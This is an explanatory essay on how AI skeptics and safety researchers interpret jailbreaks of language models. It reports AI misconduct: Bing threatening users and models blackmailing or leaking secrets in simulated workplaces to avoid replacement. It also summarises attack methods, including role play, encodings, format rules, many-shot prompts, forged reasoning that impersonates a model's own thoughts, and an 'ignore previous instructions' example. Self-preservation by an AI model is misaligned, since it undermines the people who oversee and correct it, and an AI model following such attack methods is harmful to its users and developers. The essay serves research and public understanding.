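# How AI skeptics and AI safety researchers interpret jailbreaks of language models

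## What a jailbreak is and who interprets it

A jailbreak is an input or series of inputs that gets an AI model to do something its developer meant it to refuse. The term comes from smartphones, which owners "jailbreak" to remove the manufacturer's restrictions. In AI, it applies mostly to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Users were trading jailbreaks within weeks of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and four years later developers still cannot rule them out. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, Xander Davies said the team had broken every model it had tested.

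Some critics who think language models are overrated take jailbreaks as proof that the models do not understand their instructions. Many AI safety researchers, who study how to prevent serious harm from AI, take them as early evidence that developers cannot reliably steer increasingly capable systems. Judging either interpretation requires some understanding of what makes a model refuse a request.

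### How a chatbot comes to refuse

Developers build a chatbot in stages. The first is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text, much of it from the internet. The speaker in *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a research talk, gave an outsider's estimate of something like 10 trillion tokens. After pretraining alone, a model has no particular tendency to refuse requests. It continues whatever text it receives, and the internet text it learned from includes fraud scripts and threats.

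Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, more specialised set of examples, many of which show it how to follow instructions. Safety training is the part of fine-tuning that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developer adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score well with the second model.

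Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the full text of a novel still under copyright. A pretrained model that had been trained on the book often enough might continue from the first line. After safety training, the chatbot declines with something like "I'm sorry, but as an AI language model I cannot do ..." which Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) gives as a typical refusal. If the user rephrases the request and the chatbot starts to produce the chapters, the rephrasing was a jailbreak. Jailbreaks are possible because safety training changes what the model tends to produce but leaves most of what it learned in pretraining intact.

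Some developers add a classifier, a separate model that inspects the chatbot's inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Anthropic's version, Constitutional Classifiers, is trained on artificial examples that the company generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. According to passages of Anthropic's paper that software developer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, the output classifier scores the answer token by token and can cut it off partway. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it routed queries on some risky topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of blocking them. IFLScience reported that the company had deliberately made this system conservative and expected it to catch some harmless requests too.

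"Safeguards" is the general word for all of these measures and others, such as account checks. How to interpret a jailbreak depends a good deal on which safeguard failed. A request that gets past a classifier shows a gap in the classifier, but is weak evidence about what the chatbot itself understood.

### Universal and narrow jailbreaks, prompt injection and red-teaming

A universal jailbreak is a single method that defeats a model's safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests, while a narrow jailbreak works only for one request or a small set of them. Davies compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe that a user can reuse throughout the many exchanges a harmful project would take, getting answers that are accurate as well as forbidden. He contrasts this with getting a model to say something toxic once. The difference between universal and narrow jailbreaks can matter politically.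 When the US government restricted Fable 5 in June 2026 over a reported jailbreak, Anthropic replied that officials had described only "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak".

Many people confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection, a different attack in which the attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page, to make the model act against its own user. The user is normally the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in a prompt injection. Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack that smuggles database commands into an ordinary input field. The blog post *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* records his test, under which an attack counts as prompt injection only if trusted and untrusted text are mixed. By March 2024 the confusion had annoyed him enough that he titled a post "Prompt injection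 and jailbreaking are not the same thing" (Willison, 2024).

Unlike him, the security technologist Bruce Schneier, in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), uses "prompt injection" for any wording that tricks a model into doing something it normally would not do, so the term also covers jailbreaks.

Red-teaming means attacking a system, usually with permission, to find its weaknesses. Much of what outsiders know about jailbreaks comes from red-teaming. Davies's team has worked with OpenAI to attack ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and with Anthropic to attack Constitutional Classifiers. The team reported the weaknesses it found and worked with the companies to fix them.

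### The skeptics

AI skeptics hold that people overstate the abilities or importance of current language models, but they share fewer other views than the label implies.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and the subject of AFP's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025), doubts the architecture of language models. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, he described a 1998 experiment in which he trained small neural networks to output whatever number they received. He wrote the numbers in binary and trained the networks only on even ones. They handled some new even numbers but failed systematically on odd ones. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the networks had never encountered a final 1. Marcus concluded that such systems interpolate well between familiar cases but extrapolate badly beyond them. On that view, a jailbreak is a request unlike the ones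 on which the model learned to refuse, just as the odd numbers were unlike the ones in the networks' training.

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was chief AI scientist at Meta and now chairs the startup AMI Labs, makes a related complaint. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024 that fine-tuning might cover 80% of what people ask but only a tiny share of all possible prompts. He described jailbreaking a model as going "outside of its conditioning". He proposes a different kind of machine that predicts the consequences of its actions before it takes them. In a 2025 talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he asked for systems that are safe "by design" rather than by fine-tuning. LeCun has a low opinion of language models but still worries about how they are used. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports his warning that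 agents, meaning AI systems that take actions, "might be dangerous" when they cannot foresee results.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the idea of imminent superintelligence, but they don't base their case on defects in the technology. Their 2025 essay on AI as a "normal technology" compared it to electricity. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, and that the long causal chain from the laboratory to deployment gives institutions many chances to intervene. They also think that many of the limits on an AI system are, and should be, external to it. Someone who holds that view has little reason to rely on a model's refusals alone, and so little reason for alarm when one fails. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the name "AI skeptics" and say that only "in the Silicon Valley bubble" could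 their position pass for skepticism.

Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, blames the companies and the stories they tell. She and the sociologist Alex Hanna wrote *The AI Con*, a book described in its subtitle as a guide to fighting "Big Tech's Hype". In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, an episode of their podcast, Bender and Hanna (2026) treat a US senator's interest in existential risk as a "descent into doomerism". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, has a similar complaint about priorities. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, said in coverage on the institute's website that Anthropic's safety policy had always focused too much on possible future catastrophes and too little on harm from present systems.

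### The safety researchers

AI safety research is divided by where the harm starts. In misuse, a person uses a model as a tool to do harm. Jailbreaks are directly relevant to misuse because that person may need one to get the model's help. Davies's work is mostly on misuse. For instance, his team tries to extract answers that would assist biological misuse and measures how long that takes.

A model is misaligned when its own behaviour departs from what its developers intended, even without a malicious user. Marcus (2025), in *LLMs*, quotes an Anthropic experiment in which models from every developer tested sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets in simulated workplaces when they had no other way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. Anthropic added that it had not seen such behaviour in real use. A jailbreak is only indirect evidence about such cases, because a person deliberately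 causes the behaviour. But if a developer's training methods cannot make a model refuse consistently, a researcher may reasonably ask how well those methods have instilled anything else.

AI safety researchers do not all share the same forecast. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports on interviews with 17 safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024. The existential catastrophe they described most often was a takeover by a misaligned AI system. Seven accepted this account to some degree, two explicitly disagreed, and one worried more about the misuse of open-source models. The paper stresses that its sample was small and unrepresentative. The interviews also predate most of the jailbreak evidence.

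### The security practitioners

Software security professionals often fit neither group. They judge a defence by whether it holds against someone trying to beat it, rather than by how well it does on average. When Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Opus 4, with safeguards on, had stopped 89% of prompt injection attacks in one test, Willison replied that in application security "99% is a failing grade".

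Either camp could cite Schneier. His January 2026 essay imagines a drive-through customer who orders a cheeseburger, then tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the contents of the cash drawer. He says language models comply with such requests although no worker would, which sounds like the skeptics' case. Five months later, Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI*, attributed the danger to the general trend of rising capabilities, which is closer to what safety researchers fear. In the same period, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *The Anthropic ‘Fable’ saga proves* (2026), he called Fable itself merely "another incremental improvement".

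Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read the report behind the Fable order and denied that it described a failure at all. The model had helped people find and repair faults in code, which defenders need it to do. In the passages that Willison (2026) quotes, she says that this "is not a guardrail bypass". Her objection is about whether a jailbreak occurred, which comes before any argument over what a jailbreak shows.

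### Where the labels overlap

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter, as Murray (2023) quotes it, described AI systems that "no one — not even their creators — can understand, predict, or reliably control". In *The Open Letter Controversy*, Marcus confirmed that he had signed it and insisted that his opinion of the technology had not changed. He still thought language models were unreliable and far from general intelligence, but he thought they could tear society apart anyway because companies were deploying unreliable systems very quickly with almost no regulation.

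Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who had a heated public debate with Marcus in 2019, signed the same letter for nearly the opposite reason. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, he pointed to an "unexpected acceleration" in what the systems could do. Bender rejected the letter's framing as "unhinged AI hype", but she told Marketplace in *Without AI regulation, the “information apocalypse” looms, expert says* (2023) that she agreed with some of its policy ideas. People who have a low opinion of the models' abilities can therefore hold different views on the danger and on regulation.

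Skeptics and safety researchers also use some of the same evidence. In *New Ways to Corrupt LLMs*, Marcus (2025) calls language models "statistics without comprehension", and much of his support comes from experiments by Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher. In one experiment, Evans's team fine-tuned a model on outdated bird names, and it began to answer other questions as if it were living in the 19th century. Marcus reads the result as a sign of shallow learning. It is equally an example of training having unintended effects, which is a concern for safety researchers.

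### Two inferences from one failure

Both main readings start from the observation that the safeguard failed. The first concludes that the model did not understand its instruction, because the developer told it not to do something and it did so anyway when somebody asked in an unusual way. This assumes that a system which understood the rule would have kept to it, but people can understand a rule and still be tricked into breaking it. A bank clerk who falls for a con artist knows that customers may not empty other people's accounts. The conclusion needs evidence about how the model handles the request, specifically whether it recognises the forbidden content in its new wording and, if so, why it still answers.

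The second inference, which concludes that the developer cannot steer the model, also has a gap. A safeguard that breaks under deliberate attack may work adequately when nobody is attacking, and one that breaks today may hold after another year of effort. Researchers concerned with misuse need only the weaker claim that safeguards do not stop a determined user, while those concerned with misalignment need the stronger claim that training does not reliably control how the model behaves even when no user is attacking it.

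A person can draw both conclusions. Marcus does so in his June 2025 post about a single jailbreak of Claude, writing of language models in general that "we can't control them" and of Claude that it "doesn't really understand its instructions". But either claim could be true without the other. A model with little understanding might be quite safe if it had good classifiers and a narrow set of permissions. A model that understood its instructions and did something else would be harder to manage than one that failed to understand them.

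## ChatGPT's first months: one set of failures, two explanations

### The 2022 argument about failure

About six months before ChatGPT appeared, Gary Marcus and Scott Alexander argued in public about what a language model's mistakes mean. Alexander is a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and takes the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously. The mistakes were lapses of common sense, not broken refusals, but each man soon applied the same reasoning to jailbreaks.

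In January 2020 Marcus had published a list of simple prompts on which GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, failed. One prompt described two trophies on a table and then added another, and GPT-2 gave the total as five. Later that year he and his collaborator Ernest Davis published a similar list for GPT-3. In one of their prompts, someone adds a spoonful of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead."

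In June 2022, Alexander ran the old prompts through a newer version of GPT-3 for Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*. It passed between five and seven of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly he marked, and he gave it four and a half out of six on prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed. He concluded that the failures Marcus offered as signs of missing intelligence tended to disappear within a year or two, when somebody built a bigger model. He added that Marcus might still be right that something was missing, but that these examples did not show it.

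Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, agreed that the newer models were more likely to get any given question right but denied that the general problems had gone away. In his view, the models still had no "cognitive models of the world", and the larger ones had simply learned from more examples of how people string words together. Davis pointed out that Alexander had rerun only the prompts that the older model got wrong, so he could not have noticed any that only the newer one got wrong. When Davis went through the full set of GPT-3 questions, he found a smaller improvement and some backsliding. Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis could find plenty of reasoning failures in GPT-4 within a day of getting access to it.

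Alexander declined because he expected to lose. In Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, he argued that the real disagreement was over whether the improvement would stop short of human ability. GPT-3 was about a hundred times the size of GPT-2 and reasoned noticeably better. It was still a thousand times smaller than a human brain, by a comparison he called irresponsible. He could not see why its errors should count against the whole approach. Marcus replied in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* that he had called the failures evidence, never proof. He put the chance that AI needed a paradigm shift at 90%, while Alexander's own forecasts implied 60%.

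By then the two men agreed on most of what a tester could observe. Both expected larger models to do better and people to keep finding faults in them.

### Getting around ChatGPT's refusals

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In its launch post, the company admitted that the model would "sometimes respond to harmful instructions", and within days users showed how easily they could make it do so. Steven Piantadosi, who heads a language laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, got it to write code that classed only white or Asian men as good scientists. *OpenAI Chatbot Spits Out Biased Musings, Despite Guardrails* (Alba, 2022) reported that OpenAI then changed the response, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested users give such answers a "thumbs down". Piantadosi thought this left the company's work to its customers, and wanted "a serious look at the architecture,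 training data and goals".

Most early methods took no technical skill. Users asked the model to play a character, told it that it was in a mode without restrictions, or put a forbidden question in an odd style or a computer encoding. In February, Gaumond and Wittes (2023) wrote in *It Was Smart for an AI* that ChatGPT "keeps on writing bigoted content" despite telling users that it would not. In April, Fortune (2023) described a small but growing community of jailbreakers that included anonymous Reddit users, tech workers and university professors. A website called Jailbreak Chat featured their prompts.

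### Alexander's essay of December 2022

Alexander wrote about these episodes on Astral Codex Ten less than a month after the release. He compared them with an experiment by Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory. Redwood had tried to build a system that would continue stories without ever injuring a character. A language model trained on fan fiction proposed the next sentence, and a classifier rejected any sentence it scored as too likely to contain an injury. Redwood then hired contractors to write descriptions of injuries that the classifier would miss, and retrained the classifier on the examples they found.

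According to Alexander, Redwood had to find and punish about 6,000 wrong responses to cut the failure rate in half. Another 6,000 might halve it again, but the rate might never reach zero. He thought OpenAI was following the same strategy, with stronger motivation and many more examples.

The experiment was a weaker guide to ChatGPT than this account suggests. Redwood had trained a separate filter, whereas OpenAI used human feedback to change how the chatbot itself answered. The figure that halved also measured deliberate attacks. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, reported that on ordinary story prompts the filter had cut injurious sentences from about 2.4% to 0.003% before it was trained on any of the contractors' attacks. Training on the attacks did not measurably improve that rate, but it did raise the average time that contractors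 using the team's rewriting tool needed to find a failure, from 13 minutes to 26.

Some of the remaining failures look like Marcus's kind of problem. Alexander's earlier Astral Codex Ten post, *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*, describes a story in which Jackie must press a button before a timer runs out or a crate will crush her legs. In the next sentence the timer runs out, but the system did not recognise this as an injury. Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* attributed part of the disappointing result to small models that "weren't smart enough" to learn much from the examples. A filter that does not recognise an injury can fail even if it is "trying its best", and Redwood classed this as a failure of capability rather than of alignment. The team expected that a much bigger model would have improved the results without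 teaching the team much about alignment.

The December essay then described three problems with training by human feedback, the first being that it does not work very well. OpenAI had tried hard to produce a chatbot that would not embarrass it, but users could get around the training by changing the style or encoding of a request. People can be persuaded too, but someone who refuses to reveal a secret won't reveal it just because the question is asked in baby talk. Alexander called the model "an alien that has been beaten into a shape" that looks roughly human.

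He also thought that the training could make answers worse when it succeeded. The people who rate answers presumably want them to be helpful, true and inoffensive, but sometimes no answer is all three, so punishing the model for one fault could push it towards another. ChatGPT would invent facts that made its answers seem helpful. Asked about the average heights of men and women, it gave an inoffensive answer that was false.

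Alexander's third objection was that a sufficiently capable future AI could behave well while people were watching and wait until later to do what it wanted. He said that ChatGPT was too "dumb" to form such a plan, so its jailbreaks are not evidence that any model would.

The part of Alexander's essay most relevant to Marcus's position is about rules. Alexander recalled people saying, ten years earlier, that any AI intelligent enough to cause trouble would know that its programmers did not want it to. ChatGPT could explain very well what its programmers wanted and then do something else. When asked to play Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known advocate of AI safety, it would explain in his voice why what it was doing was wrong, and then keep doing it. Alexander was unsure whether this resembled his own habit of eating bagels when he knew that vegetables were healthier.

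If the description is right, a model can know a rule without following it, and teaching it to understand the rule better will not be enough to make it comply. But a transcript is weak evidence for this, because a system that did not understand the rule could produce the same conversation as one that understood and ignored it. It would only have to write two plausible passages, the first in the style of a safety advocate and the second in the style of whatever the user had asked for.

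### Marcus on the guardrails

Marcus gave the second explanation in *Inside the Heart of ChatGPT's Darkness* (February 2023), where he called the guardrails "lipstick on an amoral pig". He wrote that ChatGPT never reasons about right and wrong, and that its behaviour depends on how closely the words of a request match words in its training material, including the material that human raters had judged. A user can therefore get an answer to a request it would otherwise refuse by changing the wording.

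Marcus's examples came from people testing the system. One of them, the software engineer Shawn Oakley, had obtained conspiracy theories about politicians and vaccine misinformation with invented studies. Marcus fully expected OpenAI to fix a particular failure once he had published it, but he expected others to turn up soon, "because the patches are invariably superficial".

Marcus and Alexander both expected a long series of patches and new jailbreaks, and both compared the model to an alien. Marcus wrote that people were fooling themselves if they thought they could align such systems using "finite amounts of data", which is close to what a pessimistic safety researcher would say. But Marcus thought the guardrails covered a text-matching system with no values at all, which propagandists could use immediately and governments had barely begun to regulate. Alexander was thinking about ChatGPT's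 successors. People at the AI companies had told him that they had no better method ready for when much smarter systems would run vital infrastructure.

### Bing, where users hardly had to try

In February 2023, Microsoft gave early users a new Bing chatbot built with OpenAI's technology. In a conversation reproduced by Willison, a user asked where he could see the latest Avatar film. Bing told him that the film was not out yet and would open in December 2022, then gave the current date as 12 February 2023. In more alarming conversations, the chatbot threatened users who had tweeted about probing its secrets and told one man to leave his wife, according to *Bing Unbound*, a roundup published that month.

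Microsoft blamed long conversations. GeekWire quoted the company as saying that trouble tended to start in sessions of 15 or more questions, and Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* announced a limit of five exchanges per session. Conversation length cannot be the whole explanation, since the user who asked about the film got a wrong answer almost at once.

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger thought Bing was worse than the ChatGPT jailbreaks he had seen. In *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, he wrote that the quality of the fine-tuning surprised him and offered a "scary hypothesis" that such failures are harder to remove from larger and more capable models. Marcus's *Why is Bing so reckless?* suggested that Microsoft might have attached safety training developed for an older model to a newer one, where it no longer worked. Reinforcement learning is fragile in this way. A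 DeepMind system that set records on Atari games broke down when the paddle in one game was moved up a few pixels. Marcus wanted Congress to find out what had happened and start setting restrictions.

A commenter under Hubinger's post suggested a simpler explanation, that Bing ran on an early version of GPT-4 that had never been trained with human feedback, and later added that this had turned out to be correct. If so, Hubinger and Marcus were both explaining the failure of a safeguard that was largely absent, and Bing is better evidence of how Microsoft prepared a product for release than of how well safety training holds up.

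### Which predictions held

Alexander was right about Marcus's examples of reasoning errors. The post *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reported that GPT-4 solved 15 of Marcus's problems that GPT-3 had failed. Marcus had expected that it would still be easy to make bigger models of the same kind fail at everyday reasoning, and that expectation has held up poorly.

Both men expected new jailbreaks to follow the fixes, and they were right. Four years later, Davies's team at the AI Security Institute was still jailbreaking every model it tested. Because both sides predicted this, it is not evidence for one over the other.

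Everyday reasoning errors became much rarer as models improved, but jailbreaks remained possible. If jailbreaks were only failures to understand, better understanding should have removed most of them. This favours Alexander, who doubted that intelligence alone would make a model obey, although he had heard rumours that smarter models still in development did a little better.

The comparison is not quite fair to Marcus, though. Alexander tested reasoning with a fixed list of old questions, whereas a jailbreaker keeps trying new wordings until one works. With a day to search, Marcus and Davis would have found new reasoning errors in GPT-4 too, which is why Alexander would not take the bet. A narrower version of Marcus's diagnosis could also be correct, since a model might understand a great deal and still base its refusals on a request's surface features. That would be a defect in its safety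 training and would not support Marcus's broader claim, repeated in 2024 and 2025, that language models do not understand what they are told.

Alexander's most specific guess was that patching might bring OpenAI, in "a few months or years", to the usual standard of computer security, where "Mossad and a few obsessives can break it" and everyone else uses the product as intended. (Mossad is Israel's foreign intelligence service.) Months proved too optimistic, given what Fortune found in April 2023, but years was closer. In tests from 2025 and 2026, specialists needed far longer to break the best-protected systems, though they still succeeded, and people with little skill could still break some other models. Developers made this progress partly by adding classifiers around the chatbot, a method Alexander had not described, as well as by correcting the chatbot itself.

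Alexander would not have found this very reassuring. Ordinary computer security tolerates occasional break-ins because most of them do limited damage, but he argued that the patching strategy "falls apart" once a single failure would be disastrous. Redwood had chosen its story experiment as practice for that situation.

### The appeal for an alliance

Alexander ended his essay by asking the people who want "less racist AI now" and the people who fear being killed by "murderbots in twenty years" to get on the same side. He argued that neither group would get what it wanted until companies learned to control their models. This is persuasive as a point about technique, because a company that cannot stop its chatbot from producing racist text will have the same trouble with weapons instructions. But the two groups can agree on why a safeguard failed and still compete for research money and legislators'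 attention, so the argument is less persuasive about priorities.

Several prominent critics of AI hype rejected this sort of appeal. After the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter in March 2023, some of the strongest criticism came from researchers working on the social risks of AI. According to Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, these researchers objected that the letter dwelt on speculative risks and disregarded harms the industry was already causing.

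That July, Bender (2023), in *Talking about a ‘schism’ is ahistorical*, objected to journalists who had asked her about a split between AI safety and AI ethics, because she did not accept that the two groups had ever been one. In the text, which OODA Loop reposted, she contrasted people studying "actual harms" with people whose fears came from "fantasies of all-powerful 'AIs' going rogue". She was not answering Alexander, but joining forces on his terms would have meant treating something she considered part of the hype as a serious risk.

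Marcus did not have this difficulty and signed the pause letter. Other critics made similar demands without forming an alliance. In the AI Now Institute's *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions*, co-executive director Sarah Myers West responded to a later jailbreak by saying that "companies can't be left to do their own homework" and calling for robust testing of models before release.

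## Experiments on why jailbreaks work, and what they show about the model

Marcus and Alexander argued mainly from transcripts, which show that a model failed to refuse but seldom why. Researchers can learn more by changing one feature of a request and counting how often the model still refuses. When they have access to the model's parameters, they can also measure what happens inside it between the request and the answer.

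### Two causes proposed in 2023

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, traced jailbreaks to two faults in safety training, one of which they called competing objectives. Training rewards a chatbot for continuing text plausibly, following instructions and refusing harmful requests. An attacker can make these goals conflict, for instance by adding innocent-looking rules about the form of the answer that an ordinary refusal would break. The model tends to follow the rules because its training discouraged it from refusing harmless instructions. Once it has begun an answer in the required form, switching to a refusal would be unlike most of the text it learned from.

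The other fault is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers many more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model gains abilities in areas where nobody taught it to refuse. For example, large models learned to read some computer encodings, but their safety training probably contained few harmful requests written in them.

The researchers tested these ideas on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo. They took 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming work, tried 30 methods on them, and labelled the answers by hand. An answer counted as a jailbreak if it addressed the forbidden request, even if it was inaccurate. The figures therefore measure how often refusals failed, and are weak evidence of how dangerous the answers were.

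Most single methods worked on a minority of requests, but combinations did much better. The best combination succeeded on 94% of the requests with GPT-4, and another succeeded on 84% with Claude. For every request, at least one method worked on each model. The team then ran its three strongest attacks on 317 requests it had not looked at while designing the attacks. At least one of the three succeeded on 96% of these with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude.

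The control conditions are more informative than these high rates, which are compatible with almost any theory of why jailbreaks work. GPT-4 complied with 22% of the requests when given one rule about the form of the answer, and with 6% when given a neutral version that a refusal could easily satisfy. With another set of rules, it complied with 25% of requests, and with none when the researchers reversed the instructions. The competing-objectives explanation would predict both results.

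GPT-4 complied with 34% of encoded requests and GPT-3.5 Turbo with only 3%. GPT-3.5 Turbo complied less because it understood less, not because it was better at refusing. Its answers were unclear in 91% of cases, often because it could not read the request. This is hard to reconcile with the view that jailbreaks work because models lack understanding. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium, describes a repeated finding that models too weak to decode a request respond harmlessly, while stronger ones comply unless their safety training covers the altered form. In the benchmark's own tests, encodings drew unsafe answers less than 15% of the time, compared with about 36% for role play and prompt templates.

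Claude v1.3 refused every harmful request presented as role play, including those using a method that worked on 75% of requests to GPT-4. But it also refused a harmless request presented the same way. Anthropic seems to have trained the model to avoid a format popular with jailbreakers, which did not stop the other attacks. This supports the narrow version of Marcus's diagnosis, that refusals depend on a request's surface features.

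Wei and his co-authors could not inspect the commercial models or their training data, so their evidence for the two causes was indirect. Some later studies have examined the internal workings of models. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) reports a conflict between a model's tendency to continue text and its safety behaviour, and links each to different attention heads, the components that combine information from different parts of a text.

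Attackers have found ways to search for weaknesses with less effort. *Jailbreak Context Lingers* (2026) describes automated attacks in which a program uses a model's internal calculations to optimise a string of text, or one model repeatedly rewrites prompts to defeat another. Many-shot jailbreaking, which Anthropic reported in April 2024, fills a long prompt with invented examples of a model complying.

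### Role confusion

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found another cause in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. A chatbot receives everything as a single stream of text, in which hidden tags mark what comes from the developer, the user, an outside source such as a web page, or the model's own earlier reasoning. The tags are supposed to determine how much authority each passage has. A model should treat a web page as information, never as a command, but it can normally trust its own reasoning and act on it.

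The researchers suspected that models identify the source of a passage by its style and largely ignore the tag that labels it. To test this, they added forged reasoning to 313 harmful requests. The added text imitated the model's private reasoning and concluded that the model could answer, but the tags still marked it as coming from the user. The six OpenAI models tested complied with at most 4% of the plain requests and standard jailbreaks. With the forged reasoning, three of them complied more than 80% of the time, and the other three, all versions of GPT-5, complied between 17% and 52% of the time.

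Forgeries with absurd justifications, such as one based on the colour of the user's shirt, worked almost as often as those with plausible ones (60% versus 63% of the time). Style mattered far more than plausibility. When another model reworded the forgeries, keeping the argument but removing the vocabulary and sentence patterns typical of the target's reasoning, their average success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

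Ye and colleagues also looked for the confusion inside open-weight models. They put different tags around identical passages of web text and trained a simple classifier to recognise the tag from the model's internal state. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag. For the forged reasoning, the classifier gave an average probability of 79% that the text was the model's own reasoning, compared with 68% for the genuine reasoning. Rewording the forged reasoning reduced the figure to 29%. Across 626 attempts, the attack succeeded 9% of the time in the group with the lowest scores and 90% in the group with the highest.

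The same thing happened with prompt injection. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the success rate rose from 2% to 70% as the hidden command registered more strongly as something the user had written.

A skeptic can fairly point out that a system that understood its situation well would not confuse a stranger's words with its own conclusions. Ye and colleagues think that current models resist attacks mostly by memorising familiar patterns, which is close to Marcus's complaint about superficial patches. But the confusion they measured is about who is speaking, so a model could correctly classify a request as harmful and still answer it because it mistook a stranger's permission for its own. Their internal measurements cover only four models, of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and their theory applies only to attacks that impersonate a more trusted source, which many jailbreaks do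 not.

### Marcus on guarantees and understanding

On the day Anthropic reported many-shot jailbreaking, Marcus wrote that nobody knows exactly how language models work, so "nobody can ever issue strong guarantees around them". As he had in 2023, he expected new attacks to follow the patches. He cited a basic rule of computer security, to give attackers as few ways in as possible, and thought a language model gives them an apparently infinite number. Companies were promising agents with almost complete access to people's devices, so this would matter much more than if the models stayed in the laboratory.

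Wei and his co-authors had reached a similar view of the attacks, since simple methods can be combined in a vast number of ways. Nobody could offer a strong guarantee in 2024. The claim that nobody ever could is doubtful, because people who don't understand how a system works today may later understand it well enough.

In June 2025, Marcus made the stronger claim that Claude "doesn't really understand its instructions". His reason was that Anthropic's system prompt, the standing instructions Claude receives before a conversation, told it not to help anyone build biological weapons, yet "a bit of jailbreaking" could get it to help anyway. He also warned readers against attributing intentions to such systems, writing that a model that seems to lie or threaten is only putting words together in context. His best hope was a different kind of architecture that would be easier to instruct.

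Marcus observed that Claude could not keep to its instructions, and his explanation is that it did not understand them. Whether the explanation works depends on what "understand" means. If it means working out what a user wants, the encoding results count against him, because GPT-4 was easier to attack than GPT-3.5 Turbo in the cases where it understood more. If it means recognising that a request falls under the rule, experimenters can test for it, and several have. Marcus may mean something more demanding, that a system understands a rule only if it follows the rule however someone words the request. In that sense every jailbreak proves him right, but "doesn't understand" then just means "doesn't reliably obey" and doesn't explain the failure.

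### The inner misalignment argument

Some safety researchers worry that a model may understand the rule and still break it. A 2026 post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, makes this argument under the title *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*. It disputes the hopeful view that capable models will learn human values from their training data, where those values appear everywhere, so alignment should be fairly easy.

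The post considers only blatant cases, such as a request for instructions to make a nerve agent. Its first premise is that the model knows it should not answer, because a system that has read most of the internet can predict that people would disapprove. The post adds that models apparently know this even while jailbroken. The second premise is that the training signal was correct, because no human rater marked such an answer as good. The third is that AI companies have every commercial, legal and reputational reason to fix the problem.

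Jailbreakers still succeed by changing the language, tense or format of a request. According to the post, the model must therefore have learned "narrow proxies" that produce refusals on familiar examples, instead of the rule against helping people do serious harm. This would be inner misalignment, in which training rewards the right behaviour but the model learns a different rule that produces that behaviour only during training. The post argues that if training instilled any values by default, it should have instilled the rule against helping with serious harm, which is simple, common in the training data and heavily reinforced.

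The second premise is the hardest to reconcile with the experiments. Wei and his co-authors trace competing objectives to the training objective itself, which trades safety off against following instructions and staying close to the pretrained model. On their account, the developers rewarded a compromise, so a model that sometimes follows an instruction instead of refusing may have learned that compromise quite accurately. Mismatched generalisation fits the post better, because there the training did reward refusal, but the refusals did not carry over to unfamiliar kinds of request.

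The third premise overlooks that companies also want their chatbots to answer harmless questions. Suppressing one class of attack too bluntly can interfere with this, as it did with Claude v1.3. A jailbreak may survive for years partly because the company isn't willing to give up the helpfulness it would lose by blocking it.

### Three replies

A footnote to the LessWrong post addresses the objection that jailbreaks are merely an adversarial weakness, meaning that the model follows the rule in ordinary use but a determined attacker can find exceptions. According to the footnote, this does not fit models that "seem to know the rule and break it anyway". But the bank clerk fooled by a con artist also knows the rule and breaks it under pressure, so a model that does the same may still have only an adversarial weakness.

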